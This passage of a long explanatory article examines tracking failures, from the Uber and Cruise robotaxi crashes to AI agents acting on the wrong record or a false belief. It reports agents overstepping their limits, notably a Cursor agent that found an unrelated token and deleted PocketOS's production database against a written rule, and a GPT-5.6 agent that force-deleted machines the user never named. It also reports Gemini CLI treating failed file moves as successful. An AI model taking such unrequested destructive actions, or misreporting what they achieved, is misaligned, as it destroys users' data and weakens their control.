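Removing the delay alone would have barely changed the impact speed. Based on the recorded speeds, the SUV was about 22 m from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph when the emergency began. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to under 20 mph. But if braking could build up by only 5 m/s² each second, the SUV would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Predicting her path a few seconds earlier would have helped far more.

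The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever the ADS was on, without fully replacing it.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to account for pedestrians who might cross outside a crosswalk. The company also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and let braking build up four times as fast. Uber reported no increase in false alarms from removing the delay, though it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

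Uber also simulated the crash with the new software, which identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross the SUV's path, and braked in time to avoid her. The new software labelled her correctly, so the simulation does not show how much keeping her history would have helped if the labels had kept changing.

### The Cruise crash

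On October 2, 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just hit, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). In a filing with a California regulator, Cruise (2024) released a law firm's review of its conduct and a redacted analysis of the crash by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two into a single timeline, shortened here.

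| Time from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 s | The robotaxi starts tracking the pedestrian |
| −7.9 s | She enters the crosswalk |
| −4.7 s | She stops in the lane to the robotaxi's left, blocked by oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 s | A Nissan in that lane hits her |
| −2.0 s | The robotaxi drops her track, then detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
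| −0.25 s | The robotaxi sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | It stops |
| 1.83 s | It moves forward again, dragging her |
| 8.8 s | It stops for the last time |

The software lost track of her after 36 seconds. It then braked because it detected occupied space in front of the car, not because it was tracking a pedestrian there. Koopman describes this as consistent with "forgetting" her. A person just hit by a car a few feet away is almost certainly still nearby, but the software did not infer this.

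At 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi's impact, the paths the software predicted for the Nissan and the pedestrian were already consistent with a collision between them. The software compared each path with the robotaxi's own plan, but did not consider that the two might collide.

Inaccurate tracking then caused the collision software to misclassify the impact. The software used the tracks from just before the impact to work out which part of the car had hit something. By then, the laser scanners it relied on were detecting little of the pedestrian except a raised leg. The software placed her at the side of the car instead of in front, and classified the collision as a side impact.

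The robotaxi would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but it treated a side impact as less severe and tried to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software looked for another place to stop. The car set off again 0.05 seconds after stopping, before remote staff could assess the scene.

Exponent identified the wrong diagnosis as the root cause of this second movement, and the map error as a contributing factor. It ruled out the intermittent labels as a cause, because the collision software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person and based its response on her estimated position.

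Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. The car reached 7.7 mph. It stopped only because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which triggered a fault response. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

In both crashes, the sensors detected the pedestrian well before impact, but the software failed to track her continuously. In Tempe, Uber's software measured the woman's position but discarded the history that showed where she was going when it changed her label. Cruise's software tracked a different pedestrian for a long time before losing her position. Keeping a track's history when its label changes addresses the fault in Uber's software, but would not have located the pedestrian under Cruise's robotaxi.

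Ordinary coasting would not have located her either. The software estimated her speed at 2.6 mph when the Nissan hit her, so a track that coasted at that speed for 2 seconds would have moved only about 2 m. But the Nissan carried her forward and threw her into the next lane. A useful estimate would have had to cover a wide area around the Nissan, including the robotaxi's lane, until the software found her again.

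### Was the Cruise crash too unusual to plan for?

Cruise's chief executive at the time called the crash an "extremely rare event" and an "edge case". Employees used terms such as "unrealistic" when discussing whether the car could have tracked the pedestrian through the crash. In a blog post, Cruise wrote that a hit-and-run driver had launched the pedestrian into the path of its car, which "unavoidably struck her".

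Exponent supported this view of the first impact by comparing the robotaxi with a human driver. People typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking from that speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. The robotaxi hit her only 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, so a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too.

Koopman replies that a robotaxi company should expect other people to cause dangerous situations, and that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. He also objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. Exponent accepts that the robotaxi could accelerate towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk because the software confidently predicted that she would be gone in time, but it judges the car's late braking against a human's reactions.

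Exponent's own figures partly support Koopman. They show the robotaxi could have avoided her completely if it had requested braking by the time she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. It sent the command about half a second later. A driver who waited for her to land would have braked too late, and software would have had to respond instantly. But a car that began to slow when the Nissan hit her would have had another two seconds. Exponent nevertheless concludes that the collision might have been unavoidable even with a response to the Nissan's impact. The redactions make it hard to reconcile that conclusion with the 0.78-second deadline.

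The argument from rarity is even weaker for the dragging. Exponent accepts that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. An unusual crash may put a pedestrian where the software doesn't predict one, but there is good reason for a car to stay still after it hits something it can't identify.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. It told regulators that the updated software would have kept the car stationary in the October crash. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) describes the recall as concerning the car's behaviour after a collision, so the remedy did not depend on tracking a pedestrian throughout the collision. Cruise has since ceased operations.

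### Training software to remember hidden road users

Some newer driving systems use a single trained model to detect road users, predict their movements and plan the car's path. Such a model can lose track of a road user even without a hand-written rule for deleting tracks. Papais and colleagues trace this partly to the training data, which usually leave out road users who return no laser or radar signal. Standard scoring also counts predictions of hidden road users as false alarms, which favors systems that stop tracking them.

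Papais and colleagues added estimated positions for hidden road users to nuScenes, raising the number of labelled positions from 932,000 to 1.33 million. They then modified an existing system, SparseDrive. One new component predicts where remembered road users are now without using the current camera images, and another combines these predictions with current detections. The resulting system, BeyondSight, predicts and corrects like the filter in the first section, but learns both steps from data.

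The table compares the two systems. Detection scores run from 0 to 1, and the path error is the average distance between the system's planned path and the path the recorded car took.

| Measure | SparseDrive | BeyondSight |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of visible road users | 0.415 | 0.421 |
| Detection of hidden road users | 0 | 0.249 |
| Path error, all scenes | 0.61 m | 0.54 m |
| Path error, scenes with relevant hidden road users | 0.64 m | 0.56 m |
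| Collision rate, all scenes | 0.08% | 0.07% |
| Collision rate, scenes with relevant hidden road users | 0.163% | 0.08% |

The improvement needed both the memory component and the new data. With the standard labels, adding the component left the score for hidden road users at zero. With the new labels, SparseDrive scored 0.021 without the component and 0.126 with it, and further changes raised it to 0.249. The extra computation reduced the speed only from 6.1 to 6.0 frames a second on one graphics card.

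The evidence for safer driving is much weaker than the evidence for better memory. Only 600 scenes have relevant hidden road users, so collision rates of 0.163% and 0.08% represent at most a few collisions in the plans. The test also compares plans with recorded drives, so no car follows the plans and no other road user reacts to them.

Nobody measured where road users were while they were hidden, so Papais and colleagues estimated the positions used for scoring by assuming fairly smooth movement. The benchmark therefore does not test what happens when a pedestrian suddenly stops or turns behind a van. BeyondSight can also keep an outdated entry during a long occlusion, leaving the car to plan around someone who is no longer there.

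In computer-generated video, researchers can record exactly where a hidden object goes. *iSEE* (2026) presents a method for learning object permanence without hand-made labels and uses such videos to classify the method's failures. Sometimes the remembered object moves in the wrong direction, moves while the real one stays still, or stays still while the real one moves. In other cases, the system was following the wrong object before the target disappeared, or had underestimated the target's size. A longer memory would not correct any of these errors.

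BeyondSight's internal estimates are not calibrated probabilities, so a planner can't rely on them to judge how uncertain a remembered position is. Papais and colleagues list uncertainty-aware memory as future work.

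## Confusing records, accounts and resources in software

A software agent that has to cancel an order for one of two customers named Maria Gonzalez must find the right record from what the records contain. Customer records have no equivalent of motion, which helps a tracker tell two cyclists apart because each should be close to where the last scan put it. If the agent picks the wrong record, the command still succeeds and the shop's database shows an ordinary cancellation.

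### Names, identifiers and scope

An agent can confuse a name, an identifier and the thing they both refer to. A name is what people call something, such as "Maria Gonzalez" or "the launch document". An identifier is a code that a system assigns to one record, such as ACC-9700 for an account. The thing itself is the actual customer or document. Many customers can share a name, and one customer can have several accounts. If that customer asks to close "my account", the agent may close one and leave the others open.

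Identifiers are safer than names, but a system can give an old identifier to something new, as with track number 4474 in the Vincennes case. The same thing happens if a company deletes account 5120 from its database and gives the number to its next customer. An agent that stored "5120" last month will then change the new customer's account, and the database will accept the command because 5120 is a valid account. Companies can avoid this by never reissuing a number.

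An identifier also has a scope, which is the environment, company or customer it covers. A firm's French and German subsidiaries can each have an invoice 1042. Software companies usually test changes in a staging environment, which is a copy of the production environment that customers use. The two often contain databases with the same name, so an agent can copy a name correctly and still act on the wrong database. It can also assume that a command affects only one environment when it affects both.

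### Record linkage

Statisticians met this problem long before AI agents did, when they merged census, hospital and tax files that had no identifier in common. They call the task record linkage, and it is data association without motion. In 1969, Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter of Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics published the theory on which most later probabilistic methods build. It gives each field, such as surname, a likelihood ratio:

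ratio = P(field agrees | same person) / P(field agrees | different people)

Suppose a company has 10,000 customer records and exactly one belongs to the person asking for help. The surname the person gives matches the right record 90% of the time, because some people change their name when they marry and clerks sometimes misspell names. It matches a wrong record 1% of the time, so a surname match is 0.9 / 0.01 = 90 times as likely for the right record as for a wrong one. Birth year matches for 95% of right records and 2% of wrong ones, a ratio of 47.5. If the two fields are independent, a match on both is 90 × 47.5 = 4,275 times as likely for the right record.

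Agreement on both fields multiplies the odds that a particular record is the right one by 4,275, raising them from 1 to 9,999 to 4,275 to 9,999, a probability of about 30%. Counting records gives the same answer. About two of the 9,999 wrong records will agree on both fields by chance, while the right one agrees on both 85.5% of the time.

The 30% is the probability that an agreeing record is the right one if the agent knows nothing about the other records. If the agent has searched all 10,000 and found no other record that agrees, the probability rises to about 75%. Checking a third field, such as the postcode, can help more. If postcodes agree for 90% of right records and 0.1% of wrong ones, agreement raises the 30% to 99.7%, and disagreement lowers it to 4%.

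Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the fields are independent among the wrong records, and the records of family members violate that assumption. Twins usually share a surname, a birth date and, as children, an address, so matching all three does little to tell them apart. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) cites a goal of the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, that staff use at least two patient identifiers. The protection this gives depends on which two they use, since surname and birth year are a weak pair and full name and full date of birth are a much stronger one.

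Fellegi and Sunter set two thresholds for matching records. Software links a pair that scores above the upper threshold, rejects a pair that scores below the lower one, and sends any pair in between to a clerk. They proved that, for given rates of wrong links and missed links, this rule leaves the fewest cases for the clerk. An agent has the same three options, except that it sends uncertain cases to the user.

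### What agents do when two records fit

*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested five models on 60 office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" about a launch when the company has more than one Alex. Agents that had to act always chose the right tool but applied it to the wrong person, file or event in 24% to 26% of runs.

These results are a poor guide to everyday risk. Some tasks had no single right answer, but the test required the agents to act and counted any action as an error. Many of the other errors came from calendar tasks, in which the agents typically rescheduled an internal meeting about a launch instead of the launch itself. The agents made no errors on tasks with similar customer accounts or several versions of a document.

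Babu and Indukuri then had the agents act only when one candidate was clearly the best, and ask otherwise. The agents no longer acted on the wrong entity, but the share of tasks they completed fell from 74% to 32%. They stopped in 68% of runs, although only about 8% of the tasks lacked a single right answer.

Whether an agent notices a second matching record depends heavily on what its search tool returns. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. Either one or two reservations matched the name, and nobody could undo the cancellation. They tested 36 earlier models and three of the newest, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The table shows how often the agents went ahead.

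| Reservations that fit | What the search returned | Earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | That reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | The first match only | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | The first match and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

When the search returned a count of two, the newest models always opened the second record and then held back from acting. Most earlier models did not open it, although most could report the count correctly when asked. Knowing that another Sophia Silva existed affected the earlier models much less than seeing her reservation did.

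No model did well when the search returned only the first match, and Zhao and colleagues prove that none could. If the search returns the same result whether one record fits or two, the agent can't tell the two cases apart, so until it asks someone, it must act equally often in both. Extra caution doesn't change this. A note that other reservations might match cut the newest models' rate of acting to below 15%, even when only one reservation existed.

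The user's claims also affected whether models acted. In another set of tasks, the user asked the agent to delete a folder or similar record and said it was empty. Among the 27 earlier models that reliably acted when this was true, the rate of acting fell from 95% to 28% when the record showed a count of one item inside. With the same count but no claim from the user, they acted in 67% of runs, so the false claim made them more careful. Adding "there is only one" to requests like the Sophia Silva one had the opposite effect. Among the 18 models that reliably acted on a single match, it raised the rate of acting from 65% to 78%, even though the search result showed a count of two. The models seemed to check claims about a record they had opened but trust claims about records they hadn't.

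Zhao and colleagues also tested for this problem in tau-bench, an existing benchmark with a simulated shop. Its lookup tool returns the first customer with a given name and US zip code. No two original customers share both, so the benchmark could not reveal the flaw. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code as an existing one. When the tool returned the added customer first, 13 earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations and disclosed the other customer's data in over 90%. Two of the newest models changed the wrong account in about a fifth.

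The next table compares four lookup designs, using earlier models that served a user who knows their own street address. Each figure is an average over the two orders in which the shop might store the customers. When only one customer matched, the agents completed 66.0% of tasks.

| What the lookup returns | Wrong account changed | Other customer's data disclosed | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
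| The first match | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, with the street address partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Nothing until the user's street matches | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

When the address was partly hidden, the agents read out both addresses so the user could choose. This revealed the other customer's street name in 64% of the conversations where it could, a drawback that these columns don't measure. The design guarantees the zeros in the last row if the user is truthful, so the informative result in that row is that the check did not reduce completion.

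The error rates apply only when two customers share a name and zip code, a situation the researchers deliberately set up. If that happened in one request in 1,000, and the wrong customer came first half the time, an error rate of a quarter would mean one wrong change in 8,000 requests. Zhao and colleagues also used a model to examine the source code of 418 lookup tools. Among the tools from outside the benchmarks that limit their results, about two in five don't indicate when they have left records out. But nearly all return at least ten records, so they would have shown both customers. The risk is greater for a company with dozens of customers named John Smith.

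An agent can also invent an identity when it has no record to consult. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI scribes, which write up medical consultations from audio, and found about 49 distinct identity errors across 34 consultations. One scribe described a patient as a 32-year-old woman, although he had given his name as John Smith. In another consultation the name was inaudible, and the note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. These scribes had no access to patient records. A version with access would not need to guess, but it would need to handle disagreements between the record and the audio.

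### Keeping facts attached inside the model

A model can find the right record and still mix up the details. After reading a table of 20 customers, it has to match each balance to the right name, which researchers call binding.

In 2023 and 2024, Feng and Steinhardt, among others, worked out how models keep track of pairs in short lists. In "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie", a model gathered information about each pair at the pair's last word. When asked who loves pie, it appeared to identify pie as part of the second pair and retrieve the name from that position. Most of the evidence came from lists of two or three pairs, and the explanation fitted lists of seven less well.

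Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran a model on two different texts, copied part of its internal state from one run into the other, and observed how the answer changed. They found that a model can retrieve the answer in three ways: by the position of the pair, by the word in the question ("pie"), or by a direct pointer to the answer ("Ann").

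With 20 groups of words, position alone controlled the answer near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour and often pointed to a neighbouring group. The other two routes were more precise and usually made up for this. A formula combining all three reproduced the model's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1, while one using position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating every answer as equally likely. When the researchers added 10,000 tokens of filler text, the position signal almost vanished for most of the first half of the list.

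These experiments show how models retrieve facts, but they do not measure how often models get them wrong. Every name in the lists was also different. If a list contains two people named Alex, the name presumably matches both, and the model has to rely more on position, which is a weaker signal in the middle of the list than at either end.

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) gave 16 open models eight nouns paired with eight action words, along with some random text, and asked which word went with one of the nouns. Accuracy ranged from 11% to 98% across the models. The study also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. When a model answered wrongly, the probe still found the right word about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for random guessing among the eight. So in some of these failures, the model's internal activity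 contained the right pairing, but its answer did not reflect it.

Pushing the model's internal activity towards the probe's answer raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on average across eight models. The gain was 43 points for one small model and less than one for the largest. The method also made between 3% and 36% of the previously correct answers wrong.

The probe largely failed when a later instruction replaced an earlier pairing, as when an agent reads a setting and then changes it. Telling the tested model that the later value counts did not help. It answered 22% correctly with the rule and 25% without it. Agents meet this case constantly, but the result comes from a model with only 1.4 billion parameters. The best model in the study, with 14 billion, answered 98% of the ordinary questions correctly, and leading commercial models are far larger. For those, search results that omit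 the second match are probably a greater risk than mixing up eight pairs.

### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, described the event the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS kept its data with the hosting company Railway in a volume, a unit of storage similar to a disk.

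According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found that some credentials did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume. It searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent Railway a one-line command. The command contained the token, the instruction to delete and the volume's identifier, but did not name an environment. Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without requiring confirmation.

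Crane then asked the agent to explain, and it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only" and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume's identifier. The Verge cautioned in a note on the incident that what a chatbot reports about itself needs some scepticism. A language model can write a plausible account of a mistake without any record of what led to it. The explanation does fit the known facts, since the agent was working in staging and its command affected production.

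Neither Crane nor Railway says how the guess was wrong. The agent may have had the right identifier but misjudged what the command would affect, because staging and production shared one volume. Or it may have mistaken one resource for another, because the identifier belonged to a volume used only in production.

The agent could have checked either possibility without changing anything. Railway's documentation, *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is that volume in a specific environment. It describes queries that list a project's volumes and give details of each instance. A user's post on Railway's help forum, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, shows a query that lists every volume's instances. The documentation also warns that the delete command permanently removes the volume and all its data, and it doesn't mention any limit to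 one environment.

The two companies' accounts differ on permissions. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and writes that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete volumes. He says Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single project or environment. This token covered the whole account, and he concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Crane was right that tokens can't be limited by operation, since none of the types Abdelwahab lists is restricted to a task such as changing domains.

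Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the interface the agent used did not. Railway has since added the same delay there. The volume's backups also appeared to be gone, so PocketOS first restored a copy that was three months old, and rental firms had no bookings on record for customers who were arriving. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that both companies later said the data had been recovered.

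### Permission failures and estimation failures

Many readers of the PocketOS story concluded that the agent's false belief did not matter. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* argues that the case "turns on access". A token that could only change domains would have blocked the deletion whatever the agent believed. Crane argues that the limits have to be in the token system and the interface, because a written rule is only advice to the model. The agent broke a written rule against destructive commands that the user had not requested. It would have broken that rule even if its guess had been right, because the user had not asked it to delete staging data.

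But a correct belief about the volume would probably have prevented the loss too. The agent was trying to repair staging, and neither account suggests that it would have deleted a volume it knew held production data. Abdelwahab himself writes that agents often have a wrong model of the difference between production and staging. Using a narrower token, checking the volume or following the rule would each probably have prevented the loss. Calling the case a permission failure identifies the most dependable place for a safeguard, but it doesn't rule out an error in the agent's estimate.

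A case from OpenAI's testing fits the permission argument better. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI's published safety report, describes a user who approved removing three named virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped their active processes and force-deleted coding workspaces. The user may have lost unsaved work. The agent had evidence that these were not the machines the user had named. Unless it inferred that the user had misnamed them, it exceeded its authority without mistaking one machine for another.

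OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, though the rates were low. In a test of whether models avoid overwriting a user's changes and data, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88. The later GPT-6 Astra did better at staying within its authority. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found roughly half as many signs of serious misbehaviour with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

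Permissions can't prevent every mix-up, because many agents need access to more than one of the things they might confuse. A customer-service agent, for example, must be able to change any customer's account. In the test with two matching customers, the agent had permission to change both accounts, and it changed the wrong one in about a quarter of conversations when the lookup returned that account first. The street check combines the two approaches by withholding the account identifier until the user supplies a matching detail. A stranger who knew the address would also pass the check, so Zhao and colleagues say a real service also needs authentication.

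## False beliefs about what an agent's own actions achieved

An agent that issues a command to create a folder expects the folder to exist afterwards. That expectation is a prediction, like the output of a Kalman filter's predict step, and the agent still has to correct it with an observation. If the agent records the prediction as fact, its belief becomes false as soon as a command fails, even if nobody else has changed anything.

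Suppose a command to create a folder works 98% of the time and, as on Windows, prints nothing when it succeeds. If half of the failures also print nothing, seeing no output raises the probability that the folder exists only from 98% to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.01) = 99%. Listing the contents of the parent folder would raise it to nearly 100% or lower it to nearly zero. A 1% risk hardly matters if the agent's next step is to save a copy of a file, but it matters a great deal if the agent is about to delete the original.

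Language-model agents easily form false beliefs about what their actions achieved because their plans and observations are both text in the same context. A sentence such as "Now that the folder exists, I will move the files" stays in the context even after the command to create the folder has failed, and the model processes it again each time it generates a command. Unlike a Kalman filter's prediction, the sentence comes with no estimate of its uncertainty.

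### Four routes to a false record

The simplest cause of a false belief about an action's result is a command that fails silently. On the user forum of the coding tool Cursor, a 2026 thread titled *Agent gets confused when shell tool points at directory it removes* describes an agent that deletes the folder its command line is working in. Later commands either hang or fail without an error, so the agent gets no sign that the folder is gone. Cursor replied that this is a bug.

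An action can also partly succeed. The Windows command `move *` moves the files in a folder but not its subfolders. An agent that expected it to move everything will have a partly false belief about the result, even though the command worked as designed.

A timeout can cause the opposite error, in which the agent believes that a successful action failed. Suppose five refund requests time out. Two never reached the payment system, and three went through but the reply was lost. The agent sees the same timeout in all five cases. If it records them as failures and tries again, it pays three customers twice, but if it records them as successes, two customers get nothing. It can find out which happened by checking each customer's list of refunds, once the payment system has had time to update it.

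An agent can read a result correctly and later omit part of it when summarizing its history. Suppose it tries to move 120 invoices to an archive, and the tool reports that two weren't moved because someone had them open. When the agent compresses its history, it writes "moved the invoices to the archive". Twenty steps later, it deletes the original folder, which still contains the two invoices.

### The Gemini CLI file loss

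Anuraag Gupta lost files to Gemini CLI, a Google command-line coding agent, on July 21, 2025, the date given by the AI Incident Database. Gupta is a product manager at a cybersecurity firm, not a developer, according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. He had been trying out a rival agent, Claude Code, in a test folder, and asked Gemini to rename that folder and move its files to another called "anuraag_xyz project".

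WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) summarizes the post-mortem Gupta published. Users of the technology forum Hacker News quoted and disputed parts of the post-mortem in a thread that the site frontpage reproduces. The table follows the commands in order, where `..` means the folder one level up and `*` means every file.

| Command | Intended result | What the accounts show |
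|---|---|---|
| Rename the current folder | The folder is called "AI CLI experiments" | Gemini reports that it can't rename the folder it is working in |
| `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` | A new folder next to the current one | Gemini carries on as if the folder exists, but Gupta never finds it |
| `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"` | The files go into the new folder | The files leave the current folder and the subfolders stay |
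| More `move` commands for the subfolders | The subfolders follow | Gemini treats these moves as successful too |
| Attempts to undo the moves | The files return | Gemini can't find them and reports that the original folder is empty |

Gupta concluded that Gemini never created the folder, but the evidence for this is indirect. He could not find the folder, and Gemini could not recover anything from it. The accounts include no error message from the `mkdir` command. After the files went missing, Gemini guessed that the command had "likely failed silently". One commenter suspected that Gemini CLI had blocked the command because `..` points outside the project folder, where the agent wasn't supposed to work.

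The effect of the `move` commands is less certain. According to Gupta, Windows renames a file if the destination folder doesn't exist. The first file would have become a file named "anuraag_xyz project", and each later file would have replaced the one before it, leaving only the last. The reference page tldr's *move* confirms the renaming, but there are good reasons to doubt the overwriting. According to Microsoft's documentation, `move` prompts for confirmation before overwriting a file by default. One commenter wrote that `move` won't put several files into a folder that doesn't exist, while another wrote that it creates the folder. In PowerShell, a newer Windows command line, `move` runs a different command, which doesn't overwrite files by default.

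The overwriting explanation also doesn't account for the last file, which should have ended up one level above the original folder, under the new name. A commenter who studied the output found no such file. Gupta also wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows tool works and had analyzed the failure with the help of AI. The public accounts therefore don't establish whether the commands overwrote the files or put them somewhere nobody looked.

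Whichever explanation is right, Gemini could have caught the error by listing the destination folder after running `mkdir`. The command `dir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` returns an error if the folder doesn't exist. WinBuzzer calls this a "read-after-write" check. According to Gemini's later output, its security settings prevented it from searching outside the project folder. If those settings also blocked the listing, Gemini had no way to confirm that the destination existed, so it had reason not to move the only copies of the files there.

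Adding a backslash to the end of the destination folder's name in the `move` command would also have helped. When one commenter tried this with a single file and a folder that didn't exist, Windows returned a path-not-found error and left the file where it was.

### What a transformer can track in one pass

Gemini went wrong after a few commands because it lacked an observation. A separate difficulty in longer tasks is that a language model may be unable to work out the current state even if it knows every command and all of them succeeded.

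Most language models are transformers, which produce text one token at a time. For each token, the model makes one pass through a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all positions in the text at once. A longer text therefore requires more computation in each pass, but no more sequential steps.

A model can track some things without following the order of events. An account balance is a sum, so the model can add deposits in any order. But if a series of commands rearranges the names of five files, and each command can apply any rearrangement, the result depends on the order of the commands. A theorem that David Barrington proved in 1989 places this problem among the hardest in the complexity class NC1.

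In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that what a transformer computes in one pass lies within a complexity class called TC0. Most complexity theorists believe TC0 is smaller than another class, NC1. If so, no transformer of the kind they studied can track the five files correctly over command sequences of every length. The limit doesn't apply to four files or fewer, because the problem then has a mathematical shortcut.

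The theorem assumes that the number of layers stays fixed while the text grows, that the precision of the model's arithmetic grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length, and that the model answers without writing anything down first. It implies nothing about any particular length. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu et al., 2023) showed that a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the length is enough. The model can combine neighbouring commands in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, so 1,024 commands take ten rounds, and large models have dozens of layers. However, the shortcuts that the paper's trained models learned could fail on sequences unlike those in training.

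Writing down intermediate steps changes the limit, because a model that writes out the arrangement of the files after each command only has to apply the next command to the latest arrangement. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) proved that a slightly modified transformer can track any system with a finite number of states this way if the number of steps it writes is proportional to the input length. If the number of steps grows as a polynomial of the input length, it can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

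These results show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training finds them. A trained model can also write down a wrong arrangement and build on it, and the next section covers how such errors multiply. The theorems also assume that every command succeeds. If a rename fails, a model that writes out every step perfectly still ends up with the wrong arrangement, because it only predicted the result of each step. Reading the actual file names from the disk corrects that error and makes the calculation unnecessary.

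### Comparing the implied state with the true one

Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, measured how far agents' beliefs depart from the truth during long tasks. A fixed procedure reads the agent's history and extracts the state it implies, such as which subtasks are done, what the database contains and what the agent plans to do next. A second procedure builds the true state from the benchmark's own records. The comparison gives three quantities for each step:

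error = √(sum over components of weight × difference²)

fidelity = 1 − error

gap = validity − fidelity

Validity is 1 if the action was permissible at that point and 0 otherwise. A large gap means the agent is taking valid actions based on a wrong belief. For example, an airline agent tries to cancel a booking, doesn't notice that the system refused, and books the customer on another flight. The second booking is valid, but the customer now has two flights.

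In the airline tasks of tau-bench, the gap was between 0.62 and 0.68. In the easiest level of GAIA, a set of research questions for general assistants, it reached 0.857 at the steps where the agent drew intermediate conclusions. The square root makes these figures look worse than they are. If one of a state's three equally weighted components is entirely wrong, the error is already 0.58. If every action was valid and every component was either right or entirely wrong, about 38% to 46% of the state, by weight, was wrong in the airline tasks, and about 73% was wrong at those GAIA steps.

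The GAIA figure may also partly measure unfinished work, because Song and Cai built the true state for those tasks from the benchmark's answers. An agent that has found half of the evidence differs from that state without believing anything false. Song and Cai don't name the model they tested, so it is hard to judge how far the results apply to current agents.

Wrong beliefs didn't usually last in ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does household tasks such as heating an egg and putting it somewhere. The agent had a 0.97 probability of leaving a wrong state, but also a 0.82 probability of leaving a correct one. If both figures cover the same interval and the agent only moves between these two states, it would be right about 54% of the time. Errors were more persistent in a simulated shop, where they came in longer runs than they would if each step went wrong independently.

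More checking didn't always help. Agents in the shop did best with either no intervention or stronger verification, while agents in ALFWorld did best with more exploration or memory. Searching a cupboard in ALFWorld is harmless and immediately shows what is inside, so an agent gains more from the next search than from confirming the last one.

### Giving the model a belief to query

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, tested whether agents act better when they can query a separate program for what is known about the current state. The program follows the predict and correct steps described in the first section, so it updates its record from the game's output as well as the agent's command. In ALFWorld, it stores the agent's location and possessions as facts and assigns a probability to each possible location of an object. When the agent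 searches a drawer and finds no egg, the program sets that drawer's probability to zero and raises the others. The agent can query the egg's location and get a ranked list of possible places.

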